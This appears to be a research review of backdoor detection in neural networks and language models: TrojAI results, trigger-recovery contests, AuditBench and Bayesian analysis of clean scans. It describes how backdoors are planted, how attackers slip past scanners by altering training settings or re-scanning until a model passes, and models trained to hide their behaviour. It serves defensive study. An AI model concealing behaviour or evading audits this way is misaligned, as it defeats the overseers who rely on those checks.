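*Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a way to scan for backdoors using activations, without knowing the trigger. An auditor takes a public model that they assume is clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. As in the run-time defence of Christiano and colleagues, the trained copy learns only the suspect's normal computation, because ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and checks where they differ most.

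With the Harry Potter backdoor, the difference on triggered prompts was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. On prompts close to the trigger that didn't activate the backdoor, it was 3.7 standard deviations above. These near misses matter more, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to include it in a prompt by luck. For a backdoor that responds to racist prompts, the difference on near misses was only 0.5 standard deviations above average, which would be hard to notice.

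The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by this difference and scored how well the top ten matched the groups most related to the backdoor. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.01 or 0.02. The scores for eight backdoors ranged from 0.30 to 0.74. These scores are probably somewhat generous, because the researchers added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain them. The ranking gives an auditor topics to investigate but doesn't establish that there is a backdoor, since some groups would rank highest even if both models were clean. The researchers report that an attacker who trained the backdoored model to stay close to the public one couldn't hide the difference without weakening the backdoor.

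Other recent work uses a language model with tools to investigate the model in question. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country, all trained not to admit the behaviour when asked. Many of these behaviours aren't strictly backdoors, because they don't need a particular trigger. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against admitting the behaviour made audits harder. An auditing method's success rate therefore depends heavily on how the behaviour was trained into the model.

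*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) retrains a limited part of a model to bring out hidden behaviours, and reports success on all seven AuditBench models in its main test. The researchers had first screened 13 models and kept those that showed the hidden behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. This selection makes the experiment cleaner but leaves out weaker behaviours, which an ordinary audit is most likely to miss.

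## What have the TrojAI programme and the public competitions shown?

Most scanner results so far come from the scanners' own designers, who usually planted the test backdoors as well. In TrojAI, by contrast, NIST and its partners built the models and kept the test sets secret, while competing teams wrote scanners without knowing which test models had backdoors.

IARPA presented the TrojAI programme to prospective contractors in February 2019, began work in 2020 and extended it in 2022. The final report, by Reese and colleagues, is dated 23 January 2026. The goal, according to IARPA's web page *TrojAI*, was software that could detect backdoors "quickly, accurately, and robustly" before anyone deployed the model. The teams came fairly close to this for some small models but fell well short for large language models.

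### How the tests worked

TrojAI assumed a buyer who pays someone else to train a model, receives the finished weights and has to decide whether to trust them. Four lead contractors (Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International) competed, together with university researchers. Outside teams could enter too, though IARPA had hoped for more involvement from them. Each round dealt with one kind of model and followed the same steps:

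1. NIST published a training set of models, each labelled clean or backdoored.
2. The teams designed and tuned their scanners on this set and submitted them as self-contained programs.
3. NIST ran each program on a secret test set, on its own computers and without a network connection, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could try again about every 12 hours.
4. NIST ran some of the programs on a second secret set, the holdout set, to check whether teams had tuned their scanners to the test set through repeated submissions.

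IARPA wanted automatic tools, so it didn't give the teams the test models, which people could have investigated by hand. TrojAI's scores therefore don't measure what a skilled investigator could do in a few weeks with one suspect model.

The training sets shrank as the programme went on. The first image round had 1,000 labelled models and the largest text round had 1,656, but the last round with language models had 11. In some rounds the teams got just one clean and one backdoored model. Reese and colleagues wanted to test whether a scanner could work with as little information as a real buyer has. One of the more successful methods here trains several "student" networks to imitate the suspect model and tests statistically how far they differ from it. The differences are more noticeable when the suspect model has a backdoor.

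### The models

The 19,264 models in the published rounds covered six areas. The counts below include the mitigation rounds from the programme's last year, in which teams tried to remove backdoors rather than detect them.

| Area | Models | Examples of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,882 | Judge whether a review is positive, find names, answer questions |
| Image classification | 6,790 | Recognise traffic signs on street scenes |
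| Cybersecurity | 2,568 | Recognise malware in PDF files, Android apps and network traffic |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,912 | Control an agent in a simulated world |
| Object detection | 918 | Locate objects in a picture |
| Large language models | 194 | Generate text |

The smallest models had only a few layers, and the largest had up to 9 billion parameters. Language models made up 1% of the models but a quarter of the stored data. Even a simple image model took 5 to 10 hours to train on one Nvidia A100 processor, which helps explain why the evaluators built so few large models.

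In the PDF round, the trigger was a set of numerical values rather than a visible mark such as a yellow square on a road sign. The evaluators trained small networks to classify documents by 135 measurements, such as the number of pages. They worked out which measurements mattered most to a clean network, and set between 3 and 30 of them to particular values in some of the harmless training files. The evaluators kept the labels correct and used a program to check that each altered list of measurements still corresponded to a possible PDF file.

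In the reinforcement-learning work, the evaluators also looked for a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well until it can gain by misbehaving. No agent learned this by itself, even in simulated worlds built to reward it, but it was easy to plant by poisoning the training data.

The evaluators left out models with poor ordinary accuracy or a backdoor that rarely worked, along with many that were surplus. These 28,235 models outnumber those the programme used. NIST published them as part of its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), with a warning that users shouldn't consider them high quality. Because of this selection, the main TrojAI scores measure how well scanners find backdoors that work nearly every time.

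In the largest text round, in March 2021, some of the models labelled clean were poisoned. The teams also solved that round immediately, so the evaluators excluded it from their later analysis. If the people planting the backdoors can mislabel poisoned models as clean, researchers who download a public model have some reason to doubt that it is clean.

### Two ways to win the same round

Before TrojAI switched to ROC-AUC, it scored scanners mainly by cross entropy. If a scanner gives the correct answer for a model a probability $p$, its penalty is $-\ln p$, and its score is the average penalty across models. A scanner that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. Teams beat an early round by scoring below 0.345, about half of that.

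The PDF round shows how a team could improve this score without improving its scanner. One team's program gave every model a probability of either 0 or 0.92. It got the best cross entropy of the round, 0.147, and a ROC-AUC of 0.958. These numbers would both result if the test set had 60 backdoored and 60 clean models, and the program flagged all the backdoored ones and five clean ones. Each correct flag adds $-\ln 0.92 = 0.083$ to the total loss and each false alarm adds $-\ln 0.08 = 2.53$, so the average is $(60 \times 0.083 + 5 \times 2.53)/120 = 0.147$.

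Another submission in that round, with scores spread between 0 and 1, had a much better ROC-AUC of 0.992 but a worse cross entropy of 0.244. In the September 2022 image round, a third team reduced its cross entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 over a series of submissions, while its ROC-AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966.

### Detection results by round

Reese and colleagues analysed scanners that met a cut-off, normally a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85 and a cross entropy below 0.5. The table gives the number of teams with at least one qualifying scanner and the average ROC-AUC of all qualifying scanners.

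| Round | Models | Teams above the cut-off | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Image classifiers | 2 | 0.90 |
| April 2021 | Review classifiers | 3 | 0.91 |
| January 2022 | Three text tasks combined | 4 | 0.88 |
| August 2022 | Object detectors | 10 | 0.91 |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 6 | 0.92 |
| December 2022 | PDF malware detectors | 10 | 0.95 |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 1 | 0.90 |
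| August 2023 | Agents in a simulated lava world | 5 | 0.99 |
| November 2023 | Android malware detectors | 5 | 0.95 |
| March 2024 | Botnet traffic detectors | 0 (1 after lowering it) | 0.81 |
| August 2024 | Windows malware classifiers | 0 (2 after lowering it) | 0.72 |
| October 2024 | Language models that follow instructions | 0 | All below 0.6 |

The averages exclude the failures, so the number of teams is probably a better measure of how hard a round was. A team could also submit many versions of one scanner. The 96 qualifying scanners in September 2022 came from six teams.

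The Android round is the most encouraging result. The evaluators wanted it to be difficult, so they tried existing detection methods on their backdoors before the round. The best method had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall and only 0.62 against one of the attacks. The teams still did well, and three submissions from one team averaged 0.998.

The October 2024 round had the most discouraging results. It was also the closest to the situation of someone who downloads a chatbot, because its 136 test models were language models trained to follow instructions. No scanner reached a ROC-AUC of 0.6. The scanners' cross entropy was above 1.0, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time, because they often assigned high probabilities to wrong answers.

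### Which backdoors got past the scanners?

To find out what made a backdoor hard to detect, the evaluators trained a decision tree for each good scanner. The tree predicted the scanner's verdicts from facts about each model, such as its design, training settings and type of trigger. The evaluators then measured how much each fact contributed to the tree's predictions.

In most rounds, the network's design and training dataset changed scanner performance by less than 2 percentage points. The type of trigger mattered much more. In the September 2022 image round, scanners were more than 20 points worse on backdoored models if none of the triggers was a filter over the whole picture. This is somewhat surprising, since a search for small patches misses filters, but the teams had presumably adapted to filters by then.

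The January 2022 text round is more worrying because the scanners often missed one type of trigger, which an attacker who knew this could have chosen. The qualifying scanners had an average ROC-AUC of 0.88, but they caught only 32% of the backdoored models whose trigger was a type of phrase labelled "NERPhrase", probably one planted in models that find names in text.

Reese and colleagues give a margin of 4.5 points on the 32%, which seems too small because it assumes that the 414 verdicts are independent. The verdicts came from 25 scanners, written by four teams, that examined about 17 models. If several of those models were unusually hard for some other reason, the same failure would show up 25 times.

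The effects of other factors varied from round to round. Scanners did worse on less accurate models in February 2021, but on more accurate ones in September 2022. In the February 2021 round, the Purdue–Rutgers scanners did poorly on models with few classes, and SRI's did poorly on models with many. The evaluators estimate that the settings they considered in that round allowed about 900 million different models, of which they analysed about 300.

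A scanner's settings also affected its accuracy. The evaluators took a scanner with a ROC-AUC of 0.987 and varied six of its settings one at a time, retraining it 128 times for each setting and testing each version on 119 models. When they varied the minimum number of examples in a branch of the scanner's decision trees, only 1% of the verdicts were wrong. When they varied how many features the trees could use, 21% were wrong. (The final report places this test in an object-detection round, but the names of the attacks match the PDF round.) A buyer with a single downloaded model would have to rely on the default settings, because they would lack the labelled models that the team had for choosing them.

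### Scanners outside their own round

A buyer needs a scanner that works on backdoors its designers haven't seen. To test for this, the evaluators ran each scanner from three successive image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from all three. The tasks were very similar, with synthetic traffic signs on street backgrounds.

The scanners that did well in August 2020 did somewhat worse in December and poorly on at least some of the later models. The Purdue–Rutgers scanners from December still worked on the August models, but none worked well on the February 2021 models. By February, that team had scanners that also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones, but SRI's best February scanners did badly on both.

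The broader performance of the Purdue–Rutgers scanners was a success for the programme, as Reese and colleagues say, but the gains were mostly on older rounds, for which the team already had labelled examples. Results on later rounds were generally weak, and these are more relevant to a buyer because an attacker can design a backdoor after the scanner comes out.

Overfitting within a round was a smaller problem. Some early submissions in February 2021 did very well on the training models and poorly on the secret ones, which means they were fitted to peculiarities of the training set. The teams then corrected this. Scores on the test set weren't much better than on the holdout set, so there was no sign that teams had worked out the test answers by submitting repeatedly.

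Each team had to adapt its methods substantially for every new kind of model, even when the basic idea stayed the same. Software changes also caused failures. When the evaluators tried to run old image scanners on the September 2022 models, the scanners couldn't load the models because PyTorch had changed in the meantime.

### Do several scanners work better than one?

In one study, the evaluators also combined the scanners by training a set of decision trees to turn the scores from each team's best submission into one verdict. The combination had a lower cross entropy than the best single scanner in 10 of the first 11 rounds. In the March 2021 text round, cross entropy fell from 0.252 to 0.134, though that round had the labelling problem. In the other round, it rose from 0.324 to 0.334.

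The evaluators used labelled models from the test set to determine which scanners these combinations should rely on, training on four-fifths of the set at a time and scoring the rest. A second study trained combinations on the test set and also tried them on the holdout set. They beat the individual scanners on the test set, but the holdout results were mixed. Combinations of scanners from different teams did better than combinations from one team.

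Reese and colleagues explain the benefit with Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If five scanners are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as more such scanners are added. They also cite an extension that gives better scanners more weight.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption that scanners make independent errors. Scanners that look for the same traces will tend to miss the same backdoors. Even if their errors are independent, a majority vote of five scanners that each have a 32% chance of catching a backdoor, as with the phrase triggers in the text round, catches it only 19% of the time. A different weighting could help, but choosing it would require knowing in advance which scanners work on the trigger.

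### Backdoors that work only some of the time

A backdoor that rarely works can still be useful to an attacker whose trigger comes up often, as with Hu and colleagues' coding agents. It may also need less poisoned data and leave fainter traces. The evaluators tested whether scanners would still find such backdoors, using models they had left out of the official sets.

The first test used models that answer questions about a passage. Official backdoored models in this round had to score above 0.75 on triggered inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well their answers match the attacker's. Most of the weaker models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The evaluators ran every submission to the round on the weaker models, and the median loss in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, so scanners trained on strong backdoors still found most of the weak ones.

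The second test, on language models from an April 2024 round, had very different results. The official models had triggers that worked more than 95% of the time, and four teams scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the 12 test models. The evaluators then ran each of these teams' best scanner on 12 models in which every trigger worked less than 95% of the time. The scores dropped by varying amounts, the worst to about the level of guessing.

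Twelve models is a very small sample. If six were clean and six backdoored, a scanner that guessed would have a 1 in 924 chance of a perfect score, so the four perfect scores are unlikely to be luck. But a guessing scanner could easily get a ROC-AUC anywhere between 0.15 and 0.85, so it is hard to tell how much the scanners declined on the weaker backdoors. The result justifies repeating the test with a few hundred models, if anyone can afford to build them.

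"Weak" may also be the wrong word for some of the backdoors in the second set. A trigger that worked 90% of the time would have qualified for that set, and it would be good enough for an attacker.

### What the programme concluded and what it left out

Reese and colleagues judge that the programme achieved its core objectives. They found trigger inversion arguably more successful than weight analysis in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew. They also found that scanners easily overfit, and that a method that works in one area often fails in another. They don't think any single safeguard is enough, and they recommend that buyers use a dedicated testing team or certification body, check where data and models come from, filter inputs and monitor models during use.

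They call large language models a "security crisis" and say that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete. This seems too strong for triggers that are fixed phrases and work nearly every time, given the four perfect scores in April 2024 and Microsoft's later detection of 36 out of 41 models. It seems about right for triggers that depend on a concept or the course of a conversation.

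The programme didn't cover audio or speech, agents, or reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. It also lists language models above 7 billion parameters as a gap, although its largest had 9 billion. It did limited work on backdoors planted during later stages of language-model training, and many of its early rounds used simple attacks. It lists adaptive triggers and cryptographic backdoors for future research.

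I think the lack of adaptive attackers is the most important gap for anyone using these results to make an argument about a real model.

In TrojAI, the teams received examples of the evaluators' backdoors before submitting their scanners, so the defenders could adapt to the attack rather than the other way round. In practice, an attacker can download a published scanner and keep adjusting a backdoor until the scanner no longer detects it.

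### Competitions to recover a trigger

The public competitions set a different task. Their organisers told entrants that a model had backdoors and asked them to find the triggers.

| Contest | What entrants knew beforehand | What they had to produce |
|---|---|---|
| TrojAI detection rounds | Labels for similar models | A score for each unlabelled model |
| Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 | The harmful texts that the backdoors produce | The trigger for each text |
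| Code-generation contest | Five triggers with their targets, then further targets | A trigger of at most 10 tokens for each target |
| 2024 jailbreak contest | That each model had a backdoor which unlocks harmful answers | A string that works with any prompt |

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge used Pythia, a family of open language models. The organisers scored entries on two metrics. Recall measured how similar the recovered triggers were to the planted ones. The reverse-engineering attack success rate (REASR) measured how often the recovered triggers produced the target text, whether or not they resembled the planted ones.

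*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the results of one entrant, who tried several published search methods:

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.14 | not given |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, best run | 0.167 | 0.987 |

GCG, which uses gradients to choose token swaps, found strings that produced the target text almost every time. But these strings were barely more similar to the planted triggers than the random baseline was. The other three methods failed on both measures.

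Other participants reported the same pattern in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024). They called the extra strings unintended triggers and found them hard to distinguish from the planted ones. They also doubted that anyone could recover a planted trigger from its target text alone, and suggested that the organisers might have deliberately made the backdoors easier to find.

A string that makes a model produce the target text may have nothing to do with a planted backdoor, just as patches can fool normally trained image classifiers. Running the same search for the same text on a comparable clean model would help, because a string that is equally easy to find there is no sign of tampering. The competition gave entrants the target texts, but someone searching an unknown model would also have to guess what the attacker wanted it to write.

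*MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes the contest on code-generation models, which used the same two measures, with pieces of malicious code as targets. Entrants first practised on a model with five known trigger-target pairs. The final test used models with tens of secret triggers, and entrants had 100 programming questions with correct answers to work with. Again, the organisers provided every target.

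The 2024 contest came closer to a buyer's problem, because entrants didn't have an exact text to aim for. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes several language models trained to refuse harmful requests. Their safety training data had been poisoned so that adding a secret string to any prompt made the model comply. In the earlier attack behind this idea, planting such a backdoor took about 5% mislabelled preference data in models of up to 13 billion parameters, far more than an outsider could easily get into a developer's data. The organisers published the models and datasets.

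Even a perfect result in these contests would not show that entrants could tell whether a model has a backdoor. None of the three trigger-recovery tasks required entrants to recognise a clean model as clean, so they provide no false-alarm rate. They are better evidence of what an investigator could do after an incident, when the harmful behaviour is already known.

### Government work after TrojAI

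Reese and colleagues write that other programmes at IARPA and DARPA, the US military's research agency, are looking to continue the work. In July 2025, before the final report came out, the US government's AI Action Plan directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, to assess foreign AI models, including for possible backdoors.

That task is harder than any TrojAI round. The centre would have one model, from a developer that may not cooperate, rather than a set of similar models with labels. The model could also have far more than 9 billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues warn that models are growing to tens and hundreds of billions of parameters faster than defences are being developed. The closest match in TrojAI is the October 2024 round, where no scanner reached a ROC-AUC of 0.6.

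A government evaluator has some advantages over an ordinary buyer. It has the resources to plant backdoors in copies of the suspect model and measure how many its methods find, and it may have intelligence about what an attacker would want. It can also test specific suspicions, as CrowdStrike did with politically sensitive names. A foreign model's poor scores on ordinary security tests, such as resistance to harmful requests, would not be evidence for or against a backdoor.

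## How much confidence does a clean scan give about one model?

Suppose a scanner catches 90% of the backdoored models in a benchmark, and a company's downloaded model passes the scan. The chance that this model has a backdoor depends on the scanner's detection rate, its false-alarm rate, and the probability of a backdoor before the scan, which statisticians call the prior. The 90% is only the detection rate, the chance that the scanner flags a backdoored model, so it isn't enough to calculate how likely the company's model is to be clean.

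### From a score to a probability

Let $\pi$ be the prior, $m$ the miss rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan:

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)(1-a)}.$$

Suppose 1% of models like the company's have backdoors, and the scanner misses 10% of backdoored models and flags 5% of clean ones. Of 100,000 such models, 1,000 have backdoors, and the scanner passes 100 of these. It also passes 94,050 of the 99,000 clean models. So 100 of the 94,150 models that pass have a backdoor, or about 0.11%. The scanner flags 900 backdoored models and 4,950 clean ones, so an alarm raises the probability of a backdoor to only about 15%.

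Half the models in a typical TrojAI test set have backdoors. In such a set, 95% of the models the same scanner flagged would have backdoors, as would 9.5% of the models it passed. These percentages apply to the company's model only if half of the models the company might have downloaded have backdoors.

A scanner's score can mislead when backdoors are rarer than in its training set. Suppose a scanner trained on a set in which half the models have backdoors gives a model a score of 0.9. If half of all models have backdoors, the odds are 9 to 1 that this one does. If only 1% do, the odds are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. Both figures assume that the scores are calibrated, meaning that 90% of the models scored 0.9 in a set like the training set have backdoors. Reese and colleagues found that the early TrojAI scanners were often right but poorly calibrated.

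ROC-AUC is no better as a substitute, because the meaning of a pass depends on the threshold and ROC-AUC doesn't fix one. For the scanner in the ten-model example, a pass would lower a 1% prior probability of a backdoor to 0.25% with a threshold of 0.5, and to 0.40% with a threshold of 0.68. With a threshold of 0.28, the scanner missed none of the five backdoored models, so a pass would seem to prove that a model is clean, but five models are too few to show that.

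### Where could the prior come from?

There doesn't seem to be a published measurement of how many downloadable models have backdoors, and a survey wouldn't easily provide one. Suppose researchers ran the scanner above on 1,000 public models. If none had a backdoor, the scanner would flag about 50. If 1% did, it would flag about 59. Chance alone moves the count up or down by about 7, so the survey couldn't distinguish a rate of 1% from zero. It would also miss the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can't find. Reports of known incidents are incomplete too, because a well-made backdoor may never cause an incident that anyone recognises.

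The other approach is to build the prior from the attacker positions. For each person with access, an assessor estimates the chance that they would want to plant a backdoor and succeed. A signed file from the original developer largely rules out a malicious re-uploader, while a copy uploaded by an unknown account under a similar name should get a much higher prior. The prior also depends on the buyer, since an attacker has more reason to target a bank than a student. These estimates are judgements, and two careful assessors could easily differ by a factor of ten.

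The table shows how much the prior matters. It uses the same scanner and two less favourable assumptions about the attacker that I explain below.

| Prior | After an alarm | After a pass, if the attack resembles the benchmark | After a pass, if half of plausible attacks don't | After a pass, if the attacker's models pass as often as clean ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.1% |
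| 1% | 15% | 0.11% | 0.56% | 1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% | 36% | 50% |

If the attack resembles those in the benchmark, a clean scan divides the odds of a backdoor by $(1-a)/m = 9.5$, whatever the prior odds. A laboratory can estimate this factor without knowing anything about the buyer's supplier, and the buyer can then apply it to their own prior odds.

### How many test models?

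The calculation so far treats the miss rate as known. In practice, it comes from a test on a limited number of backdoored models. If a scanner misses none of $n$, the highest true miss rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the solution of $(1-m)^n = 0.05$:

| Backdoored models tested, with no misses | The true miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
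| 29 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Four TrojAI teams scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on 12 language models in April 2024. *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, NIST's documentation for that round, states that half of the models were poisoned, which implies six of the 12. A perfect score on six poisoned models puts an upper limit of 39% on the miss rate, at 95% confidence. (If the half also covers the two published training models, both poisoned, the test set had five poisoned models and the limit is 45%.) With a miss rate of 39%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a prior of 1%, a model that passed the scan would have a 0.41% probability of containing a backdoor, nearly four times the 0.11% calculated above.

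Even this overstates the confidence a clean scan gives. A perfect ROC-AUC means that some threshold separates the backdoored models from the clean ones, but choosing that threshold requires knowing which models are backdoored. Half of the models were adapters, so if the evaluators divided the backdoors evenly between adapters and other models, only three of the backdoored models resembled an adapter that a buyer might download.

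Microsoft's test was larger, and its scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. These results are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 24% and a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. If the prior probability of a backdoor is 1%, a pass lowers it to about 0.12% at the observed rates, or to about 0.3% if both rates are at their upper limits. But these figures apply only to the one backdoor that all 41 models shared.

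Estimating the false-alarm rate requires a separate sample of clean models, and the rate depends on how honest suppliers train their models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for anomalies in the weight changes made by fine-tuning. Its threshold is the highest score among a few clean models set aside in advance. The scanner flagged every backdoored model, but it also flagged two of six clean models because the researchers had trained those two with a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training). Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms without losing any detections. Honest suppliers' training could differ in many other ways that the researchers didn't test.

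If the threshold is the highest score among $n$ clean models, the next clean model from the same source has on average a $1/(n+1)$ chance of exceeding it. For the Qwen family of language models, the threshold was set using a single clean model, so the expected false-alarm rate is 50%. An expected rate of 5% would require 19 clean models.

How often clean and backdoored models receive a verdict matters more than what the verdict is called. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that classifies models as clean, suspicious or backdoored. In a set of 22, it correctly identified four of the five backdoored models and called all the others suspicious, including all 17 clean ones. If these counts were reliable rates, a "suspicious" verdict would be evidence against a backdoor, because clean models would always receive it and backdoored ones only a fifth of the time.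 It would lower a 1% prior probability of a backdoor to 0.2%. But the researchers refined their rule on these same models, and they warn that the counts don't estimate its accuracy on others.

### Attacks unlike the benchmark

A larger test set reduces uncertainty about the scanner's miss rate only for backdoors like those the benchmark's designers chose. Suppose that only half of the backdoors an attacker might plausibly plant resemble them, and that the scanner flags the other half only as often as it flags clean models, 5% of the time. It then misses 10% of the first half and 95% of the second, or 52.5% overall. If the prior probability of a backdoor is 1%, a clean scan lowers it to about 0.56%, which is about five times what it would be if all the plausible backdoors resembled those in the benchmark.

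Improving the scanner hardly helps. Even if it caught every backdoor like those in the benchmark, a pass would still leave a 0.50% chance of a backdoor, because the scanner would miss the unfamiliar attacks that make up half the initial risk. The share of unfamiliar attacks matters much more. If that share fell from half to a tenth, a pass with the original scanner would leave a 0.20% chance.

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that a scanner can fail after a small departure from a benchmark. They ran three scanners on 140 sentiment classifiers from a round of the TrojAI benchmark. One scanner, PICCOLO, caught 81% of the backdoored models and passed 96% of the clean ones. At these rates, a pass lowers a 1% prior probability of a backdoor to 0.20%. They then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model,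 using two datasets and three kinds of trigger: a rare word, a natural sentence and an unusual sentence structure. On one dataset, also for sentiment classification, PICCOLO caught almost none of the backdoors planted with default training settings, so a pass would leave the prior almost unchanged.

Yan and colleagues next changed only how intensively the model trained on the poisoned data. TrojAI's language models came from a fairly narrow range of settings, with 1% to 10% of the examples poisoned. They tried a "conservative" recipe, which poisoned 0.5% of the examples and stopped training as soon as the backdoor worked, and an "aggressive" one, which used a high learning rate for 200 passes through the data. Each recipe made detection harder than the default did in 12 of 18 comparisons. One scanner based on weight statistics went from catching every backdoored model on a hate-speech dataset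 to catching none.

Yan and colleagues' analysis of a backdoor with a sentence trigger suggests why a scan can miss one. Conservative training weakens the backdoor, so a search may reach the trigger and not recognise it. After aggressive training, the model responds only to the exact trigger, so a gradient search has nothing to guide it there. The researchers tested only one small model and didn't measure false alarms on clean models trained with the unusual settings, so their figures don't show how much confidence a clean scan gives in general. But the figures show that an attacker can move a model outside the range a benchmark covers by changing three ordinary training settings.

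Newer scanners have different limits. Microsoft's depends on the trigger appearing in text that the suspect model generates freely, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* found this unlikely for a topic-based trigger. A clean scan is therefore good evidence against a backdoor that gives a fixed reply to a fixed phrase, but very weak evidence against one whose trigger depends on the course of a conversation.

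### Working with partial knowledge

Nobody knows what share of plausible attacks resembles a benchmark, so an exact figure such as "half" is a guess. Engineers who assess safety-critical software use conservative Bayesian inference in this situation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the ordinary Bayesian approach, which starts with a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate and updates it after each run without failure. Assessors can rarely justify a complete distribution. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of someone who is 90% confident that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001 and can't say anything more. The conservative method considers every distribution that fits this statement and reports the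 worst result.

The same idea applies to a scanner. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that the scanner's miss rate for the attacker's backdoor is at most 10%, and has no view on how high it is otherwise. In the worst case, the miss rate is exactly 10% with probability 80% and 100% with probability 20%, which averages 28%. If the prior probability of a backdoor is 1% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, a clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor to 0.30%.

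Halving the 10% miss rate would lower this to 0.25%, while raising the assessor's confidence from 80% to 95% would lower it to 0.15%. A limited budget is therefore usually better spent on finding out whether the scanner works on other kinds of backdoor than on improving its score on the kind it already catches. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the conservative answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor's knowledge becomes more complete.

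Other methods put a number on confidence in a whole argument. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one that counts the doubts assessors have resolved, so "7|9" means they have resolved seven out of nine. The method doesn't define how much each resolved doubt should raise confidence. This is a serious weakness for a clean scan, because resolving a doubt about whether the scanner ran on the right file counts as much as resolving a doubt about whether the attacker designed the backdoor to pass the scan.

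*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tried two probabilistic methods on part of a safety case about cyber misuse. One adds up the doubts about each claim, and the other multiplies the probabilities that the claims are true. If there is a 20% chance that the scanner doesn't cover the attack, a 5% chance that the measured miss rate is wrong and a 1% chance that the wrong file was scanned, adding gives a total doubt of 26% and multiplying gives about 25%. With both methods, most of the total comes from the doubt about coverage. The paper leaves open whether any realistic method could reach the very high confidence that the most serious harms would require.

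### Can the results of several scanners be multiplied?

Suppose a model has a 1% prior probability of containing a backdoor and passes two scanners, each with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the scanners' errors are independent, both miss a backdoored model only 1% of the time, and the two passes lower the probability of a backdoor to about 0.011%. If the second scanner misses every backdoor the first one misses, the probability stays at about 0.11%, its value after the first pass.

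Reese and colleagues measured how closely the scores of different scanners agreed in the first nine TrojAI rounds. The average correlation between pairs ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and the test set. Good scanners agree partly because they are right, so these correlations are not strong evidence against independent errors. Two scanners with the error rates above and fully independent errors would have a correlation of 0.72 on a benchmark where half the models have backdoors. An overall correlation doesn't show how often the second scanner misses a backdoored model that the first one missed, which is the rate that matters here.

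Other results suggest that many scanners overlap. In the December 2020 image round, a combination of five scanners from three teams had a cross entropy of 0.149 on the holdout models, and adding the other 12 eligible scanners lowered it only to 0.148. The best combination of scanners from a single team had a cross entropy of 0.233, so variety of method seems to matter more than the number of scanners. Learning how to weight the scanners is also risky. Between the test and holdout sets, the cross entropy of two kinds of combination changed by an average of 51% and 60%, compared with 14% for the best single scanners.

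A second scanner helps less if it shares a blind spot with the first, even when their errors are otherwise independent. If half of the plausible attacks are unfamiliar to both scanners, one clean scan lowers the 1% prior to 0.56%, and a second lowers it only to 0.51%. Squaring the overall miss rate of 52.5% would give 0.31%, which is too optimistic. Adding more scanners with the same blind spot never brings the probability below 0.5%. A scanner that does worse on the benchmark but detects some of the unfamiliar attacks would be a better second choice.

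### Attackers who run the scanner first

A miss rate measured on a benchmark is the chance that a random backdoored model passes. An attacker who has the scanner can plant a backdoor, scan the model and start again if the scanner flags it. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing, 29 attempts give the attacker a 95% chance of getting a model that passes. A clean model also has a 95% chance of passing, so a pass doesn't change the 1% prior probability of a backdoor.

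An attacker who keeps trying until a model passes does better than an honest supplier, whose models fail 5% of the time. A pass would then slightly raise the probability of a backdoor, from 1% to 1.05%. In reality, attempts that use the same recipe may all fail for the same reason, but the attacker can also learn from each failure, so assuming that attempts are independent may well understate the attacker's chances.

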